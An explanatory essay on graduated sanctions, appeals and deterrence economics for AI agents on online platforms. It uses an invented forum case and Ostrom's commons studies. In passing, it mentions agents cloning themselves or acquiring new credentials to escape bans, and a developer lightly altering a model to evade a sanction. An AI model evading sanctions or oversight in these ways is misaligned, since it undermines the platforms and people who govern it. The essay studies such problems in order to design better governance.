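# Graduated sanctions and appeals for AI agents on shared platforms

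## What graduated sanctions and appeals are, and what changes when the offender is an AI agent

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and become harsher for repeated or more serious violations. On an online forum, they usually take the form of a warning, then a temporary suspension, then a ban, and the member can often appeal by asking for the decision to be reviewed. The practice is much older than the internet. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation canals, included graduated sanctions as the fifth of her principles for governing a common resource (the P2P Foundation reproduces the list). Most of what researchers know about the practice concerns people, but AI agents now post, trade, edit and write code on the same platforms, and some platforms have begun to sanction them too. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents,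 has suspended accounts.

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and takes actions on a platform with little or no step-by-step human approval. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares a language model that only produces content on request to a copilot, and an agent that plans and acts towards a goal to an autopilot.

### An invented case

A software project runs a public forum where anyone may report faults in its code. Ines, a freelance developer who depends on that code, sets up an AI agent to test it every night and report whatever breaks. One night the agent files forty reports of a single fault. A volunteer moderator warns it to search for existing reports before filing. The next night it files sixty more, and he suspends the account for a day. When the suspension ends, the agent floods the forum again, and he bans the account. Ines opens the notice a week later and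 appeals. She writes that the forum's search page had been returning an error, so her agent's check for earlier reports always found nothing. She adds that nineteen of the sixty reports described a different fault that produces the same error message.

The forum is a platform, meaning a shared digital space with rules and someone able to enforce them. Code repositories and marketplaces are platforms too. Ines is the operator, the person or organisation that configures and runs an agent and can change or stop it. The moderator worked from a sanction ladder, the published list of steps with the rules for moving up and down. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, for example, ordinary disruption typically brings a block of a day to a few days, and persistent violations bring longer ones. Some blocks have no end date, though administrators may lift a block early if the user agrees to stop and appears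 to have learned. Wikipedia's administrators might have skipped the lower steps for Ines's agent, since they may block a bot without warning if it runs without approval or seems to be malfunctioning.

*Punishment and Its Discontents* (Kou, 2021) describes moderation as an imitation of legal process, in which someone flags a user's behaviour, the system adjudicates, and punishment follows. An appeal adds another stage, a request that someone review a sanction and reverse it if it was wrong. Ines makes two different complaints. If the nineteen reports were distinct, and the moderator had suspended the account over those alone, the suspension would have been a false positive, a sanction on a party that did not break the rule. Her second complaint, about the broken search page, is a request for leniency, because the agent did file duplicates.

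A platform's reversal rate is the share of appealed sanctions that it overturns. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out sanctions that nobody appealed. If Ines had never opened the notice, a mistaken ban would not have affected the rate.

Recidivism means breaking the rules again after a sanction, measured over a stated period. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) uses the word for people who offend again after a block. The result depends on the period chosen. Ines's agent cannot post during its 24-hour suspension, so measuring only those 24 hours would show no recidivism, even though the agent breaks the rules repeatedly over the following week.

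### Four aims

The moderator could have had any of four reasons for the suspension. He may have hoped that the agent, or Ines, would hold back next time to avoid a harsher penalty. This is deterrence, which prevents violations because the party expects a penalty and wants to avoid it. He may only have wanted to stop the reports that night. This is containment, which prevents violations by removing the ability to commit them, whatever the party expects or wants. He may have been trying to teach the rule to an offender that had never encountered it. Or he may have wanted to show the other members that someone enforces the rules, which makes them more likely to follow them.

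Each step of the ladder serves some of these aims better than others. A warning does nothing to contain the agent, but it can inform if someone or something reads it and can act on it. A ban stops everything the agent does through that account, but it can come without an explanation. Containment can also be partial. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists closing an agent's communication channels, cutting it off from shared memory and revoking its access to particular tools. The forum could have let Ines's agent comment on existing reports while stopping it from opening new ones.

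Whether informing the offender is enough depends on why it broke the rule. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts two accounts of why anyone obeys the law. John Austin held that law consists of commands backed by punishment, while the rival account holds that people also accept law as a standard for their own conduct. If developers train an agent to treat a platform's rules as binding, it only needs to learn the rule, and the threat of a ban adds little. Deterrence is meant for an offender that knows the rule and still stands to gain by breaking it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) counts reform as perhaps the most important thing sanctions make possible, and either informing or deterring an offender could lead to reform.

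Reassuring people may conflict with the other aims. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), which discusses the public desire to punish AI, raises the possibility that penalizing developers and users will not satisfy people and restore their confidence the way punishing the AI itself would. So a forum might come under pressure to punish the agent publicly even when the only useful step is a private message to Ines.

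All this makes results harder to interpret. If the duplicates stop, the block may have stopped them, Ines may have read the warning and fixed the search, or she may have feared losing the account. Only by observing the agent's conduct after the suspension ends can anyone distinguish the effect of the block from the other two explanations, and even then somebody has to find out what changed.

### The layers a sanction can fall on

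A human member is one person, usually with one account. When an AI agent's account floods a forum, the moderator has to choose whether to sanction the running program, its operator or the model behind it.

The narrowest target for a sanction is the instance, a single running copy of the agent. If the forum cuts off the session that is filing reports at two in the morning, that night's flood of reports ends. But the next scheduled run starts unsanctioned, and if Ines runs five copies in parallel, the other four keep running. Many platforms can't target a single instance, because several instances can share a login and an IP address may not identify any one of them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an ID for each instance, which could also link the sub-agents that an agent launches to the original. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats IDs that tell identical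 copies apart as a foundational control. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

The moderator's ban permanently stops anything from posting under that account name. Ines can still register another account, and so can her agent if it has the means. Economists call opening a new account to escape a sanction record "whitewashing". Wikipedia's administrators respond by blocking the new account too, and they may also restart the original block, but they can do this only when they recognise that the new account belongs to the same offender.

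The moderator could bar Ines herself. The ban would cover every agent she runs and every account he can trace to her. It would also block her own posts and any well-behaved agent she has, but it wouldn't affect anyone else who runs the same agent with the same settings. Wikipedia's bot policy also tends to hold the operator responsible. It treats a bot account as an alternative account of its operator, who must repair the damage it does and may face sanctions for running it outside its approved task. To bar an operator, the forum first has to know who the operator is. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), leading vendors of agent-identity systems already tie each agent cryptographically to a verified human or organisational sponsor.

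The widest target for a sanction is the underlying model, which thousands of accounts may share. Suppose the model tends to treat an empty search result as proof that no earlier report exists. Banning every agent that runs on it would end the resulting duplicates across the forum, but it would also block useful reports from operators who had built in a proper check. Only the model's developer can fix the tendency at its source, and the developer is not a member of the forum. If the fault lay in Ines's instructions instead, banning the model would shut out thousands of strangers, while she moved to a different model and kept the same faulty instructions. Wikipedia's administrators face a milder version of this problem when they block a range of IP addresses and shut out uninvolved users.

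*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a reason why the choice of layer can decide whether a sanction deters at all. It separates "thin" identification, which ties an agent's act to a human, from "thick" identification, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. It illustrates the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If each twin is happy so long as one of them gets what she wants, a penalty has to hit both. Two of Ines's agents working through one list of tests would be like the twins who share a goal, because if one agent's account were suspended, the other would file the remaining reports. Containment is less demanding than deterrence because it only has to reach whatever has the access.

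### How an AI agent differs from a human offender

Much of the evidence on sanctions comes from people, and six differences bear on how far it carries over.

**Memory.** A stateless agent remembers nothing between sessions unless its operator or the platform supplies a memory, so Ines's agent may begin each night with no record of the warning. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, concludes that sanctions on stateless agents have to work as access controls. Other agents do have memory, but according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most memory systems concentrate on writing, organising and retrieving, and almost none have code for deciding whether a stored lesson is true or how to undo it. An agent could store the wrong lesson from a suspension, such as never to report faults.

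Missing memory also weakens the case for escalating penalties. A person who floods a forum again after a warning has disregarded that warning, and the harsher penalty responds to that. A stateless agent doesn't remember the warning, so its second flood is the same program meeting the same conditions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues more generally that progressive discipline assumes a subject who persists from one offense to the next and so transfers poorly to agents, although past failures are still good evidence of unreliability. On that view, the forum may still restrict Ines's agent more tightly each time, as an engineer would retire a part that keeps failing.

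**Replacing a banned account.** People also open new accounts to escape sanctions ("whitewashing"), but this may be much easier for AI agents. "If he can open one new account he can open five," a participant said in *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of how digital art communities judge suspected use of generative AI. A person who starts again loses friends and a reputation, and cannot easily change their face or fingerprints. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls this "identity friction" and points out that an agent can potentially clone itself and acquire new credentials, like a company that folds to escape its debts and reopens under another name.

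**Speed.** Wikipedia's bot policy allows up to twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. At that rate, an agent could file 9,600 reports while a volunteer moderator sleeps for eight hours. The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu says in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day." If sanctions escalate only by the number of violations, an agent could go from warning to ban in under a minute, before anyone has read the warning.

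If a hundred agents running on one model break a rule on the same night, they may only have met the same broken search page, whereas a hundred people would probably have conspired. A sanctions ladder applied to each account separately would treat this as a hundred first offences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they share a developer or a base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Shared errors could also undermine an appeal if the reviewer runs on the model whose mistake is under review.

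**We can't assume that AI agents feel fear or shame.** Kolt doubts that penalties transfer to AI agents, because penalties rely on self-interest, which an agent arguably lacks. He adds that the problem with agents is often competence, whereas with people it is motive. Ines's agent fits this description, because no threat will repair a search page. Arbel and colleagues disagree. They argue that agents pursue goals and adjust to obstacles, so a penalty that gets in the way of the goal will change what a competent agent does, even if it has no feelings. For this to work, the agent has to learn of the penalty while it is running, and the penalty has to set back its goal more than the violation advances it. An agent that forgets each night and has one night's task to finish may meet neither condition. As for shame, AI agents learn from human text and might respond to disapproval from other agents,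 but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the effect on their later conduct as unknown.

**The operator may never read the notice.** A suspended person finds out at the next login. Ines found out after a week, and another operator might have abandoned the agent months earlier and left it running. This matters because the operator is often the only party who is certain to remember, can be embarrassed and has something to lose. Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to reply promptly to queries and bars them from using the bot account to answer messages about the bot. Under Johnson's protocol, the platform publishes each agent's sanction status for agents and operators to look up, and contacts the operator at the higher steps.

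### What to ask of the evidence

The simplest question about any sanctions ladder is whether the agent or its operator offends less afterwards, and each needs a separate answer. Ines might fix her search check and never cause trouble again, even though her agent learned nothing. Her agent might also stop posting on this forum because she had moved it to another one.

A ladder of sanctions also needs legitimacy, which is the belief of those governed that an authority has the right to make and enforce its rules. The course notes *Regulation and Prosocial Norms* list a design claim from the researchers Kraut and Resnick that consistent criteria, a chance to argue one's case and appeal procedures make moderation more legitimate and so more effective. An AI agent may not hold such beliefs, so the acceptance that counts is that of the operators and the human members. These groups may want different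 things. Ines wants a hearing, for example, while the volunteers who closed a hundred duplicates by hand may want her gone.

The hardest thing to establish is which features of the ladder reduce violations. An account's violations will fall to zero under any ladder that ends in a ban, even if every warning before the ban was useless. To show that the gradual steps help, a study has to compare them with a single fixed penalty or immediate removal, while holding constant how reliably moderators catch violations. The effect of an appeal is also hard to isolate, because a platform that offers one may also write clearer notices, and the notice alone might have been enough for Ines.

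## Models of why escalating penalties should work, and when they fail

### The deterrence condition

Economists who study law enforcement usually picture an offender who compares what a violation brings in with what it is likely to cost, an approach that Gary Becker set out in 1968. Suppose a seller on an online marketplace runs an AI agent that posts fake reviews, and each fake review brings the seller 10 dollars of extra profit. Call that gain G. The marketplace detects a fake review with probability p, and whenever it does, the seller loses S, which might be a fine, the sales missed during a suspension, or the whole value of the account. A fake review then costs the seller pS on average, so the expected profit is G − pS. The violation stops being profitable when

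pS ≥ G.

If the marketplace catches one fake review in five, p is 0.2 and S has to be at least 10 / 0.2 = 50 dollars. A fine of 10 dollars, equal to the gain, would leave the seller 8 dollars ahead on average for every fake review. If the marketplace raises p to 0.4 by catching two in five, a loss of 25 dollars is enough. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents in a simulated market, where they try to make compliance more profitable than collusion.

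A pure warning carries no immediate penalty, so it can deter only by bringing later penalties closer. How strongly it deters depends on the account's value. Suppose the marketplace bans sellers at the second flag, and even a seller who intends to behave has a one in ten chance of eventually picking up another flag, by accident or by the marketplace's mistake. If the account is worth 600 dollars, a warning lowers its expected value by a little under 60 dollars, which is enough to deter a fake review that earns 10 dollars. If the account is worth 100 dollars, the warning lowers its expected value by less than 10 dollars and deters very little. A calculating seller with the 100-dollar account would post fake reviews until the first warning, which takes five reviews on average and earns 50 dollars, then stop, because each further review would carry an expected loss of 20 dollars. A seller who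 plans to post one fake review and leave loses nothing from a warning.

### Why start low

Judged by the deterrence condition alone, the largest available penalty is best. Becker concluded that an authority can spend less on detection by making fines as heavy as possible. The platform equivalent is to ban every account at its first flag and employ fewer moderators. But platforms make mistakes, and they make many when most accounts are honest.

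Suppose 2% of a platform's 100,000 accounts are breaking a rule, and its detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 violators and 980 of the 98,000 honest accounts, so about 35% of its flags would be wrong. If the platform banned accounts at the first flag, it would ban those 980 honest accounts too.

Waiting for a second flag protects most honest accounts if the detector's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about an account today makes a mistake tomorrow no more likely. Only about 10 of the 980 honest accounts would then be flagged again. The platform would also miss more violators, because only 1,620 of the 2,000 would collect two flags. If one mistake makes another more likely, more than 10 honest accounts would be flagged again.

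| Of the 980 wrongly flagged accounts | Honest accounts flagged twice | Violators flagged twice | Share of double flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has a lasting feature that triggers the detector | 10 | 1,620 | 0.6% |
| Half have one | 495 | 1,620 | 23% |
| All have one | 980 | 1,620 | 38% |

In the worst case, the second flag makes things slightly worse than the first, because some violators escape the second flag and none of the honest accounts do. AI agents seem likely to fall towards the bottom of this table, because an agent on fixed instructions tends to repeat itself more than a person does. Nineteen of the reports from Ines's agent shared an error message with the duplicates, and a detector that treats a shared message as proof of duplication would wrongly flag those reports every night. The 980 accounts might also all be running one popular agent with one harmless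 habit. A second flag can filter out errors like these only if it comes from a different kind of check, such as a person reading the posts.

Economists have defended rising penalties on the grounds that repeated errors are rare. Chu, Hu and Huang (2000) model courts that sometimes convict innocent people. *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2001) summarises their result. Lowering the penalty for a first offence and slightly raising it for later ones leaves deterrence unchanged and reduces the harm from wrongful convictions, because courts rarely convict the same innocent person twice. This case is the top row of the table, and the argument weakens further down.

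Honest members also break rules by accident. Emons describes a 1979 model by Ariel Rubinstein in which the government leaves alone anyone with a "reasonable" record, and people still refrain from deliberate offences. The standard for a reasonable record has to depend on volume. If one action in a thousand goes wrong by accident, a person who posts ten times a day slips up about once in a hundred days, while an agent that files 9,600 reports in a night slips up nine or ten times. Both are equally careful, so for agents a violation rate makes more sense than a count.

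Some offenders did not know the rule, so no threat could have deterred them. Suppose 1,500 of the 1,800 violators that the detector catches would have complied if someone had told them the rule. A ban would be more than the platform needed for those 1,500 and a mistake for the 980 honest accounts, which together make up 2,480 of the 2,780 flagged accounts. Only about one in nine flagged accounts broke the rule knowingly. A warning is an easy way to separate these groups, provided they receive it.

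The remaining reason to start with low penalties is to keep harsher ones for worse conduct, which economists call marginal deterrence. Suppose the seller can either post fake reviews, worth 60 dollars, or hijack a rival's listing, worth 80, and the marketplace detects each with probability 0.5. A ban costs the seller 100 dollars. If both offences bring a ban, the seller nets 10 dollars on average from the reviews and 30 from the hijacking, so it hijacks the listing. If the reviews instead bring a suspension that costs 40 dollars, the seller nets 40 from them and chooses the lesser offence. The marketplace then has fewer hijackings but more fake reviews.

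*Marginal Deterrence at Work* tests this theory on a representative sample of US prison inmates, combined with fifty years of state-level measures of maximum punishment and monitoring costs. Sentences rise with the seriousness of the crime, as the theory requires. This is evidence about how states set penalties, and only indirectly about whether offenders choose the lesser crime in response. A penalty ladder that counts only repeat violations can destroy marginal deterrence. An account on its final warning faces the same ban for one more fake review as for hijacking a listing, so the ladder also needs to account for seriousness.

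### Whether the penalty should rise or fall with repetition

The reasoning so far favours mild first penalties, but in the simplest economic model of repeat offending, the best policy is to take everything the offender has at the first offence and nothing at the second.

Emons, an economist at the University of Bern, models people who can commit the same offence twice and gain b each time. The authority wants to deter both offences while spending as little as possible on detection. It can take at most a person's fixed wealth, W, so the fines for the first offence (s1) and the second (s2) have to add up to W. Raising the second fine therefore means lowering the first.

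The authority collects s1 with probability p. It collects s2 only if it catches the same person twice, which has probability p². An offender who escapes the first time and gets caught the second time has a clean record and pays s1 anyway. A dollar therefore deters more in the first fine than in the second, and Emons shows that the authority should move all of them there, with s1 = W, s2 = 0 and a detection probability of b / (W − b). With a gain of 10 and wealth of 100, his conditions give these minimum detection rates:

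| First fine | Second fine | Lowest detection rate that deters both offences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 11% |
| 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 20 | 80 | 50% |

The rising scheme in the bottom row needs a detection rate more than four times as high as the falling one. The free second offence doesn't undermine the falling scheme, because nobody can reach it without first losing 100. Someone who plans to offend, and to offend again if caught, expects to gain about 11 and lose about 11 in penalties.

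An immediate ban is the platform version of this scheme, with the account's value as W. It removes the oddity of a free second offence, because a banned account can't offend again.

But Emons's result depends on assuming that every offence is deliberate, that the authority never punishes an innocent person, and that it knows what an offence is worth. The reasons for starting with low penalties all come from dropping one of these assumptions. Emons presents the result as a puzzle for economists, and suggests that anyone who wants to justify rising penalties may have to appeal to fairness or go beyond the simple model.

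Polinsky and Rubinfeld went beyond it in 1991 with a model in which, by Emons's account, the authority cannot see how much an offender gains illicitly, and a repeat offence is a signal that the gain is high. In the marketplace, a loss of 50 dollars with p at 0.2 deters gains of up to 10 dollars. If a seller pays the 50 dollars and posts another fake review, the seller is probably making more than 10 dollars from each one, and the next penalty should be larger. The model supports rising penalties only for certain values of its parameters. It also assumes that people repeat an offence because they profit from it, which is often doubtful for AI agents. Ines's agent filed sixty more reports after its warning and Ines gained nothing from them, so raising the penalty on this basis would have wrongly assumed that she was profiting.

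In a later paper, *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, Emons (2007) assumes that law-abiding people can commit the offence by accident. He finds that penalties should rise if the gain from offending is large, but that falling penalties are still best if it is small. Rising penalties work by making honesty more attractive, not by making a life of offending less attractive. An honest person who has one accident keeps most of what they own under rising penalties, whereas falling penalties can take everything. This supports a ladder of rising penalties for members who care about keeping their accounts, but the support is weaker when an agent's accidents come from a built-in fault and so arrive in bunches.

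Another problem is that an authority might not stick to falling penalties once someone has offended. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, finds that a government interested in revenue would stick to them if the gain and harm from the offence are not too large. Otherwise, equal penalties are best.

A platform could keep the penalty fixed and increase monitoring after each offence. Emons cites a 1982 model by Landsberger and Meilijson in which past offences change the probability of detection rather than the punishment. If the marketplace checks a warned seller's reviews twice as often, the probability of detection, p, rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the loss needed to deter falls from 50 dollars to 25. Dana argued in 2001 that because authorities catch repeat offenders more easily, the deterrence model calls for penalties that decline rather than rise. For an AI agent,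 closer monitoring also works as containment, since the platform can hold each post for review.

### Penalties that grow with the size of the offence

In a separate group of models, from the study of shared resources, "graduated" instead means that fines grow with the size of a person's offence. Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, found that such fines can maximise the group's total payoff when people differ, because one flat fine will be too much for some of them and too little for others. The model is static and assumes that punishing costs nothing, so it leaves out repeat offenders and the cost of paying moderators.

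Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, add enforcement costs. Their simulated groups have to collect enough contributions to avoid a possible disaster. Some members contribute, some do not, and some contribute and also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines the shirkers. The fine, and in one version the tax too, grows with the number of shirkers in the group. When disaster is unlikely, graduating both more than triples the groups' success rate compared with keeping both fixed. Graduating only the fine gets more people to contribute, but few extra volunteers to fund enforcement. For that, the tax also has to fall when there are fewer shirkers. This is relevant to any forum with volunteer moderators, though the penalty in the model depends on how many members are shirking and not on the offender's own record.

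Whether graduated punishment works better than strict punishment also depends on who interacts with whom. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) found that it does when people interact with random partners, but not when they keep meeting the same neighbours, where strict punishment works better. None of these models includes escalation from warning to suspension to ban, so they support it only indirectly.

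### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known argument for escalation comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arrange an agency's responses to the firms it oversees in a pyramid. At the broad base, the agency uses persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and at the narrow peak it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. The agency moves up when a firm resists and back down when the firm cooperates.

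Ayres and Braithwaite think that most firms will comply at the base, partly because they consider the rules reasonable and partly because they can see the severe penalties at the peak. An agency loses the goodwill of cooperative firms if it punishes first, and the rest exploit it if it can only persuade. So they want the agency to have a severe penalty but rarely use it. In later writing Braithwaite matched the layers to different actors: persuasion for the willing, deterrence for the calculating, and incapacitation (containment) for the incompetent or irrational.

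The pyramid deals with a problem the fines models leave out. The authority doesn't know what sort of offender it has, so it tries the mild response first and learns from the result. Polinsky and Rubinfeld also treat a repeat offence as information, but in their model it can only mean that the offender gains a lot from offending. Under the pyramid it can mean bad faith or incompetence, and an inspector who talks to the firm has some chance of telling which.

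A moderator may have no such conversation with an AI agent. The agent may ignore a warning because its operator is cynical, because the operator never saw the warning, or because the agent has no way to act on it. A moderator who escalates automatically will treat all three cases as defiance and end at a ban each time. The ban still contains the agent, but the middle steps only delay it, and a fast agent can do a great deal of damage in the meantime. The pyramid works best where the moderator can reach the operator early and the operator will return under the same name.

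### What a new account costs

Ines could register again after her ban, and so could the seller. This puts a ceiling on every penalty so far. Someone facing a penalty of S can either accept it or abandon the account and open another at cost c, and will choose whichever is cheaper. The deterrence condition becomes

p × (the smaller of S and c) ≥ G.

If a new account costs 15 dollars and p is 0.2, the platform can deter only gains of up to 3 dollars, whether the official penalty is 50 dollars or 5,000. To deter the seller's gain of 10, the marketplace would have to raise the cost of a new account to 50 dollars or catch two thirds of all fake reviews. The cost of a new account also limits the effect of each step of the ladder. The seller will sit out a suspension that costs 10 dollars but abandon the account if the suspension costs 40. A warning that was equivalent to a loss of almost 60 dollars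 for the owner of a valuable account is equivalent to a loss of at most 15 if a new account is just as good.

A new account usually isn't quite as good as the old one, and platforms can make use of that difference. The cost c includes the registration fee, the time, the lost history and the way newcomers are treated. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how newcomers have to be treated. In their model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1. Someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, they earn nothing. Everybody can see the full history of each name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

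Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because players can cooperate with everyone except those who have just misbehaved. If players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name and be trusted again. In theory, the group could deter this by threatening that if anyone ever cheats, everyone will cheat from then on, but a single slip or one malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone.

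Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members, who cheat them just often enough that nobody gains by starting again as a newcomer. In the real examples they give, a seller on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers immediately, and when people trade cards online, the one without a reputation has to send first.

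Honest newcomers lose out because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each period, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring, and if a quarter are, it loses about 14%. Losses would be at the high end on a platform where agents constantly appear and vanish. Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Established members have to fare well enough compared with newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and returning, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established members. Slow starts, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a record, waste more.

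Raising the cost of a new account on the marketplace from 15 to 50 dollars would require each newcomer to forgo another 35 dollars. Perhaps two of every hundred newcomers intend to cheat, so deterring them would require the other 98 to forgo a total of 3,430 dollars.

Entry fees serve the same purpose openly but are unfair in a different way. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a dollar matters a hundred times less to the wealthy players than to the poor ones. Cheating once brings 1 extra unit, so the fee has to be around 100 to deter the wealthy. A lifetime of cooperation is worth only about 10 to the poor, so they stay out. Similarly, a company running thousands of agents could easily pay a fee that would keep a hobbyist out.

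A refundable deposit seems better than either. A deposit of 35 dollars, forfeited on a ban, would bring the seller's loss to 50 dollars and cost honest members almost nothing. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits and object that they need a central authority to judge misconduct, but a platform with moderators already has one. Deposits also make wrongful bans more expensive, so the effect on the 980 honest accounts has to be counted here too.

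They prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given community. This restores full cooperation without revealing anyone's name, although someone still has to check that each person gets only one. Polinsky and Shavell reached a related conclusion in 1998 with a model in which nobody takes a new name. As Emons reports it, the best policy in that model may be to give the maximum penalty to young first-time offenders and be lenient with old ones. A platform could likewise forgive a first offence by a five-year-old account and ban a day-old account for the same thing. But this would deny a mild first penalty to the offenders most likely not to know the rule.

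### The assumptions, for an agent and for its operator

These models apply only to an offender who remembers past penalties, looks ahead, keeps one identity and has something to lose. A human member of a forum usually meets all four conditions to some degree. With an AI agent, the program meets some of them and the person behind it meets others.

Memory matters most for escalating penalties. In Emons's model, offenders can plan to stop if caught, or to continue only if caught. A stateless agent can do neither because it doesn't know whether it has been caught. It is more like the people in Burnovski and Safra's 1994 model, who decide in advance how many offences to commit. In that model, shifting punishment from later offences to earlier ones reduces crime if detection is unlikely. A platform can partly make up for the missing memory by telling the agent at each login which step its account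 is on and what the penalty for the next violation will be. The operator can remember without these reminders once she has received the notice.

An agent with one night's task has no reason to avoid a ban that arrives next week. Its operator can look further ahead, but the models assume an offender who chooses each violation. Ines chooses only whether to spend time repairing her agent, and she gains that time if she lets the violations continue. Suppose the repair would cost her 200 dollars, the agent files forty duplicate reports a night, and the forum detects a fifth of them and charges 5 dollars for each one detected. She loses 40 dollars a night, so the repair pays for itself in five nights. Small penalties can therefore persuade an operator to repair an agent that commits many violations, as long as she knows the penalties are adding up.

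*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1" with 1% of the parameters changed. Nobody has settled how much a sanctioned agent must change before it counts as a new one. The operator, however, is still the same person. If the platform can link her accounts to her, a ban can remove all of them, so her loss is no longer capped at the price of a new account. Otherwise, she can evade the sanction as easily as her agent can.

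Operators vary widely in how much they have to lose from a sanction. A day's suspension might cost a trading firm 5,000 dollars in missed sales and cost a hobbyist nothing. *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* models this problem, in which the same sanction deters some people too much and others too little, and shows that an authority can do better by combining tools whose effects vary across people in opposite directions. A platform might pair suspensions, which hurt busy operators, with deposits, which weigh more on those with little money. Neither works on an agent whose operator has abandoned it, so the platform has to block it.

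## Field studies of shared resources and records of punished online accounts

In the villages and irrigation districts that Ostrom (1990) describes in *Governing the Commons*, nearly everyone complied with the rules, though fines rarely came to more than a small fraction of what a violator could gain. A Spanish farmer, for example, could sometimes save an entire crop by stealing water. Under the deterrence condition, such small fines should have failed. Ostrom drew her principle of graduated sanctions from places like these, where people had shared a pasture, forest or canal for at least a century and in one case for more than a thousand years.

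### Three commons

For centuries, Japanese villages held mountain forests and meadows in common and kept them closed except on set days. Ostrom relies on Margaret McKean's research on three of these villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. Most villages hired "detectives", who rode over the closed land every day in pairs looking for intruders. An occasional offender could settle the matter on the spot by giving the detectives cash and sake, which they kept. The village kept the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay the village a fine to recover any confiscated tools and horses. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was, what the offender had done before and how readily he made amends. The next sanction was ostracism, and as a last resort the village could banish him.

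The detectives and the village had a lot of discretion. A former detective in Hirano recalled finding thirty people on the closed land, including the heads of some leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them but let them pay by donating to the school.

In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota, and he kept half the money. Cheating was easy to spot because the village already had to count the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese. The fines were substantial, so not every case Ostrom studied had a mild first penalty.

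Around Valencia, farmers take turns drawing water from a canal. Each may take as much as he needs on his turn, while the next in line waits by his gate and watches. Paid guards patrol the canals, and the elected head of each canal, the syndic, can impose fines. Anyone who objects can go to a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. A presiding officer questions the people involved, who don't bring lawyers, and the court decides immediately. The syndic of the canal in question takes no part in the decision.

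The 1443 book of fines from a similar system in nearby Castellón lists 441 fines. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. With around 200 recorded thefts, the violation rate was 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would still be only about 3%.

Two thirds of the offenders appear in the book only once. Chance alone would produce a similar pattern, so this doesn't show that one small fine was enough to reform them. If the 441 fines had fallen on the 1,000 households at random, and nobody had learned anything from them, about 80% of the offenders would have appeared only once. The real figure is lower because some households kept offending. By Ostrom's figures, the third of offenders who appear more than once received about three fifths of all the fines.

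### Why small fines might be enough

Ostrom's fifth principle is that people who break the rules are likely to receive graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users, or officials who answer to the users, impose these sanctions. Her sixth principle is that users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.

To explain why this works, she borrows the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from Margaret Levi's research on taxpayers. Most taxpayers pay without anyone directly forcing them, as long as others do too. Nobody wants to be the "sucker" who follows a rule that everyone else ignores. In this account, punishment matters largely because it reassures people who are already willing to comply.

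If Ostrom is right, the fine doesn't have to cancel out the gain from the violation. A farmer caught stealing water learns that the guards would probably catch his neighbours too, which gives him a reason to go back to complying. He also loses some of his reputation for reliability among the people he lives with. A heavy fine could do harm, because someone who broke the rule in an emergency may resent it and become less willing to cooperate. But a repeat offender threatens everyone else's willingness to comply, so the users have good reason to raise the penalty.

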